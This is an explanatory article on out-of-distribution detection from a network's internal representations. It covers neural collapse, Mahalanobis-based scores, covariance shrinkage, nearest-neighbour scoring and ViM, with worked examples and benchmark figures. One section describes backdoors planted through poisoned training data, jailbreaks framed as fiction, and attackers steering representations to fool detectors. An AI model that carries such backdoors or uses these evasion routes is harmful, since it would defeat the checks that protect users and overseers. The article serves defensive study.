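# Detecting out-of-distribution and anomalous inputs from how a network's internal representations cluster

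## How inputs cluster inside a network, and what counts as unusual

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that do not come from the same source as a model's training data, which is called in-distribution data. Detection is needed because a neural network computes an answer for any input of the right format. A classifier with ten labels returns one of the ten even for a photograph of something else, sometimes with high confidence. One family of detectors therefore examines the network's internal activity. Training tends to give similar inputs similar internal activity, so an input whose activity resembles nothing from the training data may be unfamiliar or built to mislead the model.

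### Layers and representations

A neural network is a chain of calculations called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. In symbols, layer $\ell$ computes $h_\ell = \phi(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell)$, where $h_0$ is the input and training sets the weights $W_\ell$ and constants $b_\ell$. The list $h_\ell$ is the input's representation at that layer, also called its features. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions, so we can measure the distance between two representations.

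ResNet-18, a widely used image network, can be trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and truck. Each image enters the network as 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). The penultimate layer, the last before the output, reduces these to a representation $h$ of 512 numbers. The network then computes a score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$ for each class $c$, using that class's weight vector $w_c$ and bias $b_c$, and picks the class with the highest score. Two images with the same $h$ therefore get the same label, however different they look.

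A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers, and each layer produces 2,048 numbers for every token. To get a single point for a whole sentence, researchers either average the numbers over all its tokens or keep only the last token's numbers, which are the only ones that can depend on the entire text. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) uses the average.

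### How similar inputs gather

Representational convergence within a model is the tendency of similar inputs to become closer together as they pass through the layers. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) measured this in three kinds of image classifier on five datasets, recording every training image's representation at each layer. Images of the same class moved closer together mostly in the earlier layers, and then their spread levelled off, but the angles between the class averages kept widening through all the layers. The exception was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes compared with CIFAR-10's ten. The spread within its classes did not decrease significantly over training.

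In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) plotted penultimate-layer representations from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images clustered by class, while photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset lay apart from these clusters.

Most of a language model's training involves no class labels, so it is less obvious what its inputs should cluster by. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, gave five models multiple-choice questions and looked at their internal representations of the last token of each prompt. In Qwen3-8B, the clusters appeared abruptly between layers 23 and 24. On a set of easy science questions, an automatic grouping made without the answers matched the correct answer letters with a score of 0.16 at layer 23 and 0.88 at layer 24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clusters followed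 the letter the model was about to give, so a question about magnets and a question about frogs would be in the same cluster if the model was about to answer B to both.

"Similar" can mean different things at different depths and in different models. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text and images* (Acevedo, Mascaretti et al., 2025) compared pairs of photographs of the same kind of object. In DINOv2, a network whose final layer serves as input to other tasks, the neighbourhoods of the paired images matched best at the end. In image-gpt, which predicts an image piece by piece, they matched best about 42% of the way through and less well after that. In the large language model DeepSeek-V3, the neighbourhoods of sentences and their translations also matched best in the central layers.

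Martins and Dunn ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament through Llama 3.2 1B in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the early, middle and late layers that they report in detail, 98 to 99% of sentences lay closest to the average of their own language, though each had a counterpart with the same meaning in the other two. This is compatible with the result for DeepSeek-V3, because two clusters can be far apart and still have the same internal arrangement, with the same sentences as neighbours in each. But if a detector's reference data are all in Spanish, the distance between clusters will probably make a harmless French sentence look unusual.

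Separately trained networks can come to arrange the same inputs in similar ways. This convergence is distinct from clustering inside a single network, and *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) links it to the "platonic representation hypothesis".

### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) give the most exact description of clustering within a model. They trained 480 image classifiers, spanning three designs and seven datasets, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. In this late phase, the penultimate layer's activations moved towards a simple geometric pattern, which they named neural collapse.

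Write $h_{i,c}$ for the representation of training image $i$ of class $c$, $\mu_c$ for the mean of class $c$, $\mu_G$ for the mean over all images, and $C$ for the number of classes. Neural collapse consists of four tendencies:

1. Each class shrinks towards a single point (NC1). The within-class covariance, $\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top$, measures how far and in which directions images stray from their class mean, and $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
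2. The class means spread out as evenly as possible (NC2). Seen from $\mu_G$, they approach equal length, $\|\mu_c-\mu_G\| - \|\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\| \to 0$, and the cosine of the angle between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$. Three classes form an equilateral triangle. With ten classes, every pair stands about 96 degrees apart. The general shape is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
3. The weight vectors line up with the class means (NC3): $\dfrac{w_c}{\|w_c\|} - \dfrac{\mu_c-\mu_G}{\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|} \to 0$.
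4. The network's decision becomes "choose the nearest class mean" (NC4): $\arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h-\mu_c\|$.

Papyan and colleagues proved that, for the best linear classifier on such features, the last two tendencies follow from the first two. The step to NC4 is short. The squared distance from $h$ to a class mean expands to

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)\cdot(h-\mu_G) + \|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2 .$$

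The first term is the same for every class, and NC2 makes the last term the same too. Only the middle term varies between classes, so the class with the smallest distance is the one with the largest product, and by NC3 the classifier computes that product.

Under NC4, the classifier gives an input the label of the nearest class mean, however far away that mean is. An input far from all ten means therefore still gets a label, but a detector can use the distance, which the classifier discards, as a warning.

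Real networks only approach this pattern. The arrows describe training images, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse did not fully carry over to test images in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *Flat oceans* (2026) measured small networks and found concentrated features in all three non-linear families it examined, but could not establish every property in every architecture. However, Liu and Qin saw the trend by the fiftieth pass through the training data, well before full collapse, so the clusters in an ordinary, moderately trained classifier are already usable, though this leaves open whether tighter clusters make a better detector.

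### Three kinds of input to catch

#### Distribution shift

In the mildest case, there is no attacker, and the network receives a kind of input that was missing from its training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image detectors, defines a source of inputs as out-of-distribution (OOD) if nearly all of its probability falls in regions where the training distribution has almost none. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for an animal classifier.

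Researchers distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but its correct label stays the same, as with a blurred photograph of a dog. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the network has no label for. Zhang and colleagues treat the blurred dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still label it a dog, so they count flagging it as an error. A hospital might still want blurred images flagged if its scanner has drifted out of focus.

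New classes can be near the training classes or far from them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near OOD images in OpenOOD v1.5 show specific objects such as bottles and apples, much like the training photographs, while the far OOD images show digits, textures and scenery. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of sorting ambiguous for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and instead grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near OOD is therefore harder than far OOD on ImageNet partly because of how the datasets were grouped.

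Training shapes a network's features around the training classes, so an unfamiliar image, such as a picture of a texture, may activate no normal combination of them and land outside the clusters. But training gives the network no reason to develop features that its task does not need. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on only airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks fit dogs about as well, and the dogs landed largely among the cats. A distance-based detector did barely better than chance at detecting the dogs.

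#### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model, and the trigger is the input pattern that sets it off. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a traffic-sign recogniser using poisoned examples, which are training examples altered for that purpose. The recogniser read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on signs without the sticker fell by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor.

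A stop sign with a sticker looks different from a speed-limit sign, so the network has to use different features to give both the same label. The stickered signs may therefore form their own small cluster, at least in some layers. But training pulls examples with the same label together, and complete neural collapse would draw the poisoned examples onto the speed-limit mean along with the genuine ones. The poisoned examples are also part of the training data, and if a detector learns what is usual from a dataset that contains them, it will treat the trigger as usual.

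#### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input exploits a model that nobody has tampered with. For example, an attacker alters a correctly classified photograph of a cat so slightly that a person cannot see the difference, and the model labels it a truck. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a program written in good faith, whereas a backdoor is inserted deliberately. The counterpart for language models is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction.

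The image attack can leave traces, because small coordinated changes to thousands of pixels may produce combinations of features that never occur in natural photographs. A prompt padded with strings of gibberish is also unlike normal text. But the attacker chooses the input, and someone who can steer a network's output may also be able to steer its internal representations towards the middle of a legitimate cluster. A jailbreak in fluent prose is even harder to detect, since it may resemble thousands of harmless requests for stories.

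### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

A detector of this kind consists of an anomaly score and a threshold $\lambda$. The score $S(x)$ is a number that is higher the more unusual the input $x$ looks, and the detector raises an alarm when $S(x) \ge \lambda$. Some papers, including Liu and Qin's, reverse the score so that high means normal. This doesn't affect detection, but it can lead readers to misread tables.

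Suppose a detector gives five normal images anomaly scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and five OOD images scores of 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The detector is good but imperfect, because the normal image with a score of 8 ranks as more unusual than three of the OOD images.

The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Here, five OOD images and five normal ones make 25 pairs. The OOD images with scores of 5, 6 and 7 each outscore four normal images, and those with scores of 9 and 10 outscore all five. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, so the 0.537 for Li and colleagues' dogs is close to guessing.

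AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but running a detector requires choosing one. The false positive rate (FPR) at 95% is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of normal inputs pass, so lower is better. With only five normal images, all five must pass, which puts the threshold just above 8. The OOD images at 5, 6 and 7 then pass too, so the FPR at 95% is 3/5, or 60%.

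A detector can have an AUROC of 0.88 and still have a miss rate of 60%, and such gaps are not limited to tiny examples. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, which relies on the classifier's confidence, on a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the OOD images. ODIN's AUROC was 0.90, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, it also accepted 51% of the house numbers as normal.

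Papers differ on which inputs they call "positive". In much of this literature, normal inputs are positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector let through. *In or Out?* (2023) and *OODD* (2025) both define FPR this way. A newcomer would expect a false positive to be a false alarm, as it is in medicine. Other papers do count OOD inputs as positive. Their threshold catches 95% of the OOD inputs, and their FPR is the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm. In the example, that threshold is 5, only the normal image at 8 raises a false alarm, and the FPR drops from 60% to 20% with no change in the detector.

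The AUROC is the same whether normal or OOD inputs are treated as positive, but the FPR measures something different in each case. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers using each convention and some that never specify which they use. *OpenOOD* (2022) treats normal inputs as positive, but version 1.5 of the same benchmark, released a year later, switches to OOD inputs.

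## Scoring an input by its distance from the training data

The most obvious anomaly score is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from an input's representation to the nearest class mean. It treats every direction alike, but features vary much more in some directions than in others, so a displacement of two units can be common in one direction and very rare in another. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring a displacement relative to the usual spread of the training data in the same direction.

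### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a detector for any trained classifier. The network needs no further training. For a single layer, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record each one's representation $h_i$, usually at the penultimate layer.
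2. Average the representations of each class $c$ to get the class mean $\hat\mu_c$.
3. Subtract from every representation its own class mean, pool the differences from all classes, and compute one shared covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ from them. This is the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ that shrinks to zero under neural collapse.
4. For a new input $x$ with representation $h$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:
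$$S(x) = \min_c\,(h-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (h-\hat\mu_c).$$

Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that high means normal.

The inverse matrix is easier to understand after a change of axes. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors) along which the features are uncorrelated, each with its own variance $\lambda_j$ (its eigenvalue). If $l_j$ is the displacement of $h$ from a class mean along direction $j$, the squared distance is simply

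$$\sum_j \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Each term is a squared number of standard deviations. A small $\lambda_j$ gives its direction a large weight.

The score is based on the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that all the clouds have the same covariance. The logarithm of each Gaussian's density is then $-\tfrac12$ times the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant shared by all classes, so the input is most probable under the class with the smallest distance.

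Lee and colleagues justified the assumption by linking it to the softmax, the standard formula for converting a network's class scores into probabilities. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, and class $c$ has frequency $\pi_c$, the probability of class $c$ given $h$ is proportional to $\pi_c \exp(-\tfrac12 (h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c))$. Multiplying out the exponent gives a term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ that is the same for every class and cancels. This leaves $\exp(w_c\cdot h+b_c)$, with $w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and $b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\ln\pi_c$, so the class probabilities are a softmax of the scores $w_c\cdot h+b_c$.

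Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work with features distributed in many other ways, and Lee and colleagues wrote only that the features "might" be Gaussian. They found that picking the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own output. This is fairly weak evidence that the features are Gaussian, since accuracy depends on the borders between classes rather than on their outer edges, which matter for detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) later applied a formal test of normality to such features, and every class failed it.

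The score can still be useful if the assumption is only roughly true. Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers from SVHN as OOD inputs. The classifier's highest class probability, a common baseline, had an AUROC of 0.899, and the Mahalanobis score had 0.939. At the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the baseline detected 32% of the SVHN images and the Mahalanobis score 55%. ODIN, the confidence-based detector, detected 87%. The Mahalanobis method outperformed ODIN only with one or both of two additions. The first changes each input slightly to lower its distance before scoring it, and the second combines scores from several layers. With both, the method detected 96%. However, Lee and colleagues tuned these additions on 1,000 images from each dataset, including the OOD dataset used to test the method.

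### A worked example with two classes

Suppose the features have two dimensions, and two equally common classes have means $(-4,0)$ and $(4,0)$. Within each class the variance is 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. Three new inputs are at $(8,0)$, to the right of both means; $(4,2)$, directly above the right-hand mean; and $(0,0)$, halfway between the means.

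| Input | Squared Euclidean distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance to all data pooled | Relative Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(8,0)$ | 16 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| $(4,2)$ | 4 | 16 | 16.8 | −0.8 |
| $(0,0)$ | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The input $(4,2)$ is the least unusual of the three by Euclidean distance but the most unusual by Mahalanobis distance. It is four standard deviations from the mean along the second axis ($2^2/0.25=16$), while the other two are each two standard deviations away along the first ($4^2/4=4$). If the classes are Gaussian, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs falls between 5 and 6, so the detector would flag $(4,2)$ and accept the other two, including $(0,0)$, where there are hardly any training data.

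### Relative Mahalanobis

The last two columns of the table belong to a variant from Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the labels, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to this pooled Gaussian:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c\,(h-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (h-\hat\mu_c)\;-\;(h-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h-\mu_0).$$

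This is a likelihood ratio, up to a factor and a constant. It compares the input's probability under the pooled Gaussian with its probability under the best-fitting class. In the example, the pooled mean is $(0,0)$. The pooled variance along the first axis is the variance within the classes plus the variance between their means, $4+16=20$. Along the second axis the class means coincide, so the pooled variance is just the variance within the classes, 0.25.

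Subtracting the distance from the pool changes the ranking. The second coordinate of $(4,2)$ adds 16 to both its distance from the class and its distance from the pool, so it has no effect on the relative score. That score is −0.8, the same as for the class mean, and $(4,200)$ would get it too. The inputs at $(8,0)$ and $(0,0)$ no longer tie. The input at $(0,0)$ is at the centre of the pooled data, so it keeps its score of 4, while $(8,0)$ is far from the centre and its score falls by 3.2. The relative score thus discards deviations in directions that don't distinguish the classes and keeps deviations in directions that do.

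Whether that is an improvement depends on what the second axis represents. If it tracks the brightness of a photograph, $(4,2)$ may be an overexposed picture of a familiar object, and it is right to ignore the deviation. If it responds to a texture that never occurs in the training data, the relative score discards the only evidence that the input is anomalous.

Real networks have hundreds of feature dimensions, and variation in the directions that familiar and unfamiliar inputs share can hide differences in the informative ones. With 512 features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a training input from its own class mean averages exactly 512. If the features are Gaussian, the standard deviation of this squared distance is $\sqrt{2\times 512}=32$. An unfamiliar class displaced by four standard deviations in a single direction adds only 16 to the average, half the standard deviation among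 training inputs.

Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a classifier for CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as near-OOD inputs. The CIFAR-10 images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions didn't distinguish them from normal images but still contributed much of the total score. Subtracting the pooled distance reduced these directions' contribution to almost nothing, and the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81. In a simulation with one informative direction and many uninformative ones, it rose from 0.83 to 1.

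The relative score helps most in networks that have had general training but no fine-tuning (further training on labelled data for the task at hand). Ren and colleagues used features from the language model BERT to detect requests of an unknown kind in CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. Without fine-tuning, the ordinary score had an AUROC of 0.75 and the relative score 0.92. After fine-tuning, they reached 0.979 and 0.976, so the relative score no longer helped. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative features. One exception was a task with DNA sequences from unknown bacteria, where the relative score still reached 0.72 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary score. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found the same tendency across a broad set of image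 models, with the largest gains in those not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

### Feature norms and Mahalanobis++

The Mahalanobis score gives erratic results on large image models, and more accurate classifiers are not reliably better detectors. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two networks on NINCO, an image set that *In or Out?* introduced after finding ImageNet objects in other OOD test sets for ImageNet. A SwinV2 classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but its detector accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images as normal. A vision transformer trained with the augreg recipe had a lower accuracy of 84.5%, but its detector accepted only 31.3%.

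Müller and Hein traced the difference to the feature norm $\|h\|$, the length of the representation vector. If a class is Gaussian in many dimensions, its members should have nearly the same length, because random variations in hundreds of directions average out. The squared length concentrates around $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu_c\|^2$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. Müller and Hein sampled features from the fitted Gaussians and found this narrow range. The SwinV2's real features varied much more in length, both within and between classes. The augreg network's feature lengths roughly matched the Gaussian model's prediction.

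This breaks the assumption of a shared covariance. In a one-dimensional example, suppose one class has a variance of 1 and another, equally common, has a variance of 9, so the shared variance is 5. An input three units from the mean of the first class should have a squared distance of 9 under that class's own variance, but the detector computes $9/5=1.8$ and accepts it.

In the SwinV2 model, inputs with short feature vectors got low anomaly scores and inputs with long ones got high scores, whether or not the inputs were familiar. Many of the unfamiliar images had short feature vectors, so the detector did not flag them. Müller and Hein found that stretching the feature vectors of OOD images made the images easier to detect and shrinking them made the images harder to detect. This also explains why Mahalanobis detectors in *In or Out?* missed images that should be trivially easy to detect,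 such as plain black ones. An image with almost no variation produces weak activity in the network, and therefore a short feature vector.

To fix this, they divide every representation, including those of new inputs, by its length, $\hat h = h/\|h\|$, before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. On the SwinV2, the share of NINCO images accepted as normal fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Another test used 17 kinds of synthetic noise images, and the detector failed on a kind if it accepted more than 10% of those images. Scaling reduced the number of failures on three networks from 5, 10 and 14 to zero.

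Müller and Hein repeated the comparison on 44 public ImageNet models and five OOD datasets. Scaling lowered the average FPR at 95% from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped in 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were augreg transformers, whose feature lengths had not been a problem before scaling. A large ConvNeXtV2 network had the best result on NINCO. Scaling lowered its FPR from 34.6% to 18.4%, which means it still accepted nearly one in five unfamiliar images at a threshold that rejected one in twenty normal ones.

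Janiak and colleagues divide each feature vector by a power of its length, $h/\|h\|^{\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++, which scales them to unit length. The best $\beta$ varied with the model and the data. They choose it without any OOD examples, based on how many directions the training features vary in around a typical point and how quickly the variances within classes fall off from the largest to the smallest. The chosen $\beta$ often did better than fixing it at 0 or 1. *MahaVar* (2026) also builds on Mahalanobis++. It uses the variance of an input's distances to the class means, since a normal input tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others.

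### Estimating the covariance

All the Mahalanobis scores need the inverse of a covariance matrix, and estimating that matrix well takes a lot of data. A symmetric matrix for 512 features contains $512\times513/2=131{,}328$ separate numbers. With fewer examples than features, the estimate is singular, meaning it has zero variance in some directions and no inverse. Even with more examples than features, the inverse can be very inaccurate. For Gaussian features with known means, $n$ examples and $d$ features, the inverse of the estimated covariance is on average $n/(n-d-1)$ times the true inverse. With 512 features, that factor is 1.01 for 50,000 examples, 2 for 1,024 examples and almost 7 for 600. Random errors in the individual directions change the ranking of inputs, though a constant factor alone would not.

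Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, separated the effect of poor features from that of a poor covariance estimate. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, to recognise requests to a digital assistant from only 60 examples, five of each kind. When they computed the covariance from those examples, the detector had an AUROC of 0.85. When they computed it from the full training set of about 30,000 requests, without changing the network, the AUROC rose to 0.99, which shows that the features were already good enough.

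Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples. The covariance matrix was still singular at that point, because 400 is well below 768, so singularity cannot be the whole explanation. When a matrix has no inverse, Talur and colleagues use a pseudoinverse, which gives zero weight to directions with no observed variance. A covariance matrix from 60 examples has variance in at most 59 directions, so at least 709 of the 768 had no effect on the score. Each additional example adds another direction, and a few hundred apparently covered most of those that mattered for this task.

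Shrinkage is the usual remedy when more data are not available. It mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$, which has the same variance in every direction:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I .$$

Shrinkage moves every variance a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the average variance, so none stays at zero. With $\alpha=0.1$, the variances of 4 and 0.25 in the two-class example become 3.81 and 0.44. The squared distance of $(4,2)$ falls from 16 to 9.1, and that of $(8,0)$ rises from 4 to 4.2. With $\alpha=1$, all directions count equally and the ranking is Euclidean again, so values between 0 and 1 give a compromise between the Mahalanobis and Euclidean distances. The Ledoit–Wolf method picks the $\alpha$ that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, so $\alpha$ needs no manual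 tuning. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) applies this method to anomaly detection in images.

With five examples of each kind of request, a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1 raised Talur and colleagues' AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94 on one dataset and from 0.77 to 0.90 on another. Ledoit–Wolf did equally well. A cruder method that keeps each feature's own variance and sets all correlations to zero did nearly as well, which suggests that avoiding zero variances matters more than the exact method. With 1,500 examples, about two per feature, shrinkage no longer helped, and the plain and shrunken estimates both reached 0.96. These results tentatively suggest that shrinkage is worth using when there are fewer than about two examples per feature, and does little harm when there are more.

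*Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that shrinkage had only a limited effect on a Mahalanobis detector for images. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) points to a problem that shrinkage cannot fully fix. If the useful differences lie in high-variance directions, dividing by the variance suppresses them, however accurate the estimate is. *ReMaD* (2026) keeps only the highest-variance directions before inverting the covariance matrix, on the grounds that the low-variance directions mostly add noise. This is risky in some models, since Janiak and colleagues found a vision transformer whose best detection depended mainly on the low-variance directions.

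Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* that a few outlying training examples can inflate the variance in their direction, so that unfamiliar inputs in the same direction look normal. For each new input, their detector adjusts the covariance by reducing the variance along that input's direction. It does this only within the low-variance part of the space, to leave the main structure of the classes intact.

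### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour score dispenses with Gaussians. Sun and colleagues scale all training representations to unit length and store them. For a new input, they scale its representation in the same way, sort the stored ones by Euclidean distance, and use the distance to the $k$-th nearest as the anomaly score:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \|\hat h - \hat h_{(k)}\| .$$

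Here $\hat h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored representation. The squared distance between two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ is $2-2\cos\theta$, so the nearest neighbours are the training inputs whose representations point in the most similar direction.

The distance to the $k$-th neighbour also gives an estimate of density. The region within that distance of the input contains $k$ of the $n$ training points, so the density there is about $k/n$ divided by the region's size, and a larger distance means a lower density. Sun and colleagues proved that thresholding this distance gives the same decisions as an optimal classifier based on the estimated density. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions. Near-OOD inputs fit this assumption poorly because they cluster around the edges of familiar classes.

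The nearest-neighbour score works for classes of any shape because it measures distance to individual training examples. Suppose the class "boat" consists of a cluster of rowing boats and a separate cluster of container ships, with the class mean in the gap between them. A Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance from the mean, would treat an input in that gap as a typical boat, even though its nearest neighbours would all be some distance away.

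On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ and got an average FPR of 29.2% over five OOD datasets, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score did much better on house numbers, with an FPR of 9% against 28%, but much worse on photographs of places, with 84% against 48%. On ImageNet, they used $k=1{,}000$ and got an average FPR of 54.7%, against 87.4% for the Mahalanobis score.

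Some of this advantage probably comes from the scaling rather than the neighbours. In a variant of the ImageNet network, leaving out the scaling raised the nearest-neighbour score's FPR by 61 percentage points. The original Mahalanobis score has no such step. When Müller and Hein scaled the features for both methods, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR of 48.9% across their 44 models, compared with 34.9% for Mahalanobis++.

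The score also needs more memory than a Mahalanobis detector. For ImageNet, with roughly 1.3 million training images and 2,048 features per image, it requires storing about 2.6 billion numbers. A Mahalanobis detector stores 1,000 class means and one matrix, about 6 million numbers. However, Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the training images worked nearly as well as all of them, as long as $k$ shrank in proportion, from 1,000 to 10.

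### ViM: what the usual directions leave out

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines an input's features with the classifier's class scores (its logits). The features of normal images vary mostly within a limited set of directions, called the principal space. The part of a new input's features that lies outside this space is its residual. The network's final layer may discard much of the residual, so an image with a large residual can still get a confident label.

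ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, works as follows:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the biases $b_c$ drop out of the class scores. Find the $D$ directions in which the training features extend furthest, which form the principal space. Wang and colleagues use 1,000 directions for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for smaller ones.
2. For a new input, compute the length $\|r\|$ of the residual.
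3. Multiply it by a constant $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of shrinkage), chosen so that on training images the average of $\alpha\|r\|$ equals the average of the highest class score.
4. Treat $\alpha\|r\|$ as the score of an additional, "virtual" class, and apply the softmax to all the scores together. The probability of the virtual class is the anomaly score.

Suppose an image's highest class score is 12, the others are near zero, and its virtual score is 8. The virtual class gets a probability of about $1/(1+e^{4})$, or 2%. If the two values are the other way round, it gets 98%. Ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by

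$$\alpha\|r\| - \ln\sum_c e^{\,w_c\cdot h+b_c},$$

so an input looks unusual if its residual is large or if no class score is high.

The residual is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, and Guo and colleagues write both as $\sqrt{(h-a)^\top M (h-a)}$, where $a$ is a reference point and the matrix $M$ sets the weight of each direction. The Mahalanobis distance weights each direction by one over its variance, while the residual gives directions a weight of 0 inside the principal space and 1 outside it. ViM therefore relies on the low-variance directions that Ren and colleagues found uninformative. The two findings are compatible because they concern different inputs. Ren and colleagues studied near OOD images, which share most of their features with the training classes. In Wang and colleagues' tests on BiT, a large ResNet, texture images had the longest residuals, averaging 8.2, and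 ViM reached an AUROC of 0.99 on them. Photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection had the shortest, averaging 4.7, and ViM's AUROC on them was 0.89, below that of two methods based on the classifier's output.

Across four OOD datasets, ViM averaged 0.909 on BiT, compared with 0.866 for the Mahalanobis score, 0.841 for the residual alone and 0.785 for the class scores alone. On a vision transformer with broader training, ViM and Mahalanobis performed almost equally (0.962 and 0.960).

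### Choosing a score

The 44 models in Müller and Hein's study allow a direct comparison. The figures are average false positive rates, meaning the share of out-of-distribution images accepted as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

| Score | Average over five OOD datasets | NINCO only |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability (baseline) | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 61.5% |
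| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 54.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 38.9% | 43.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% |

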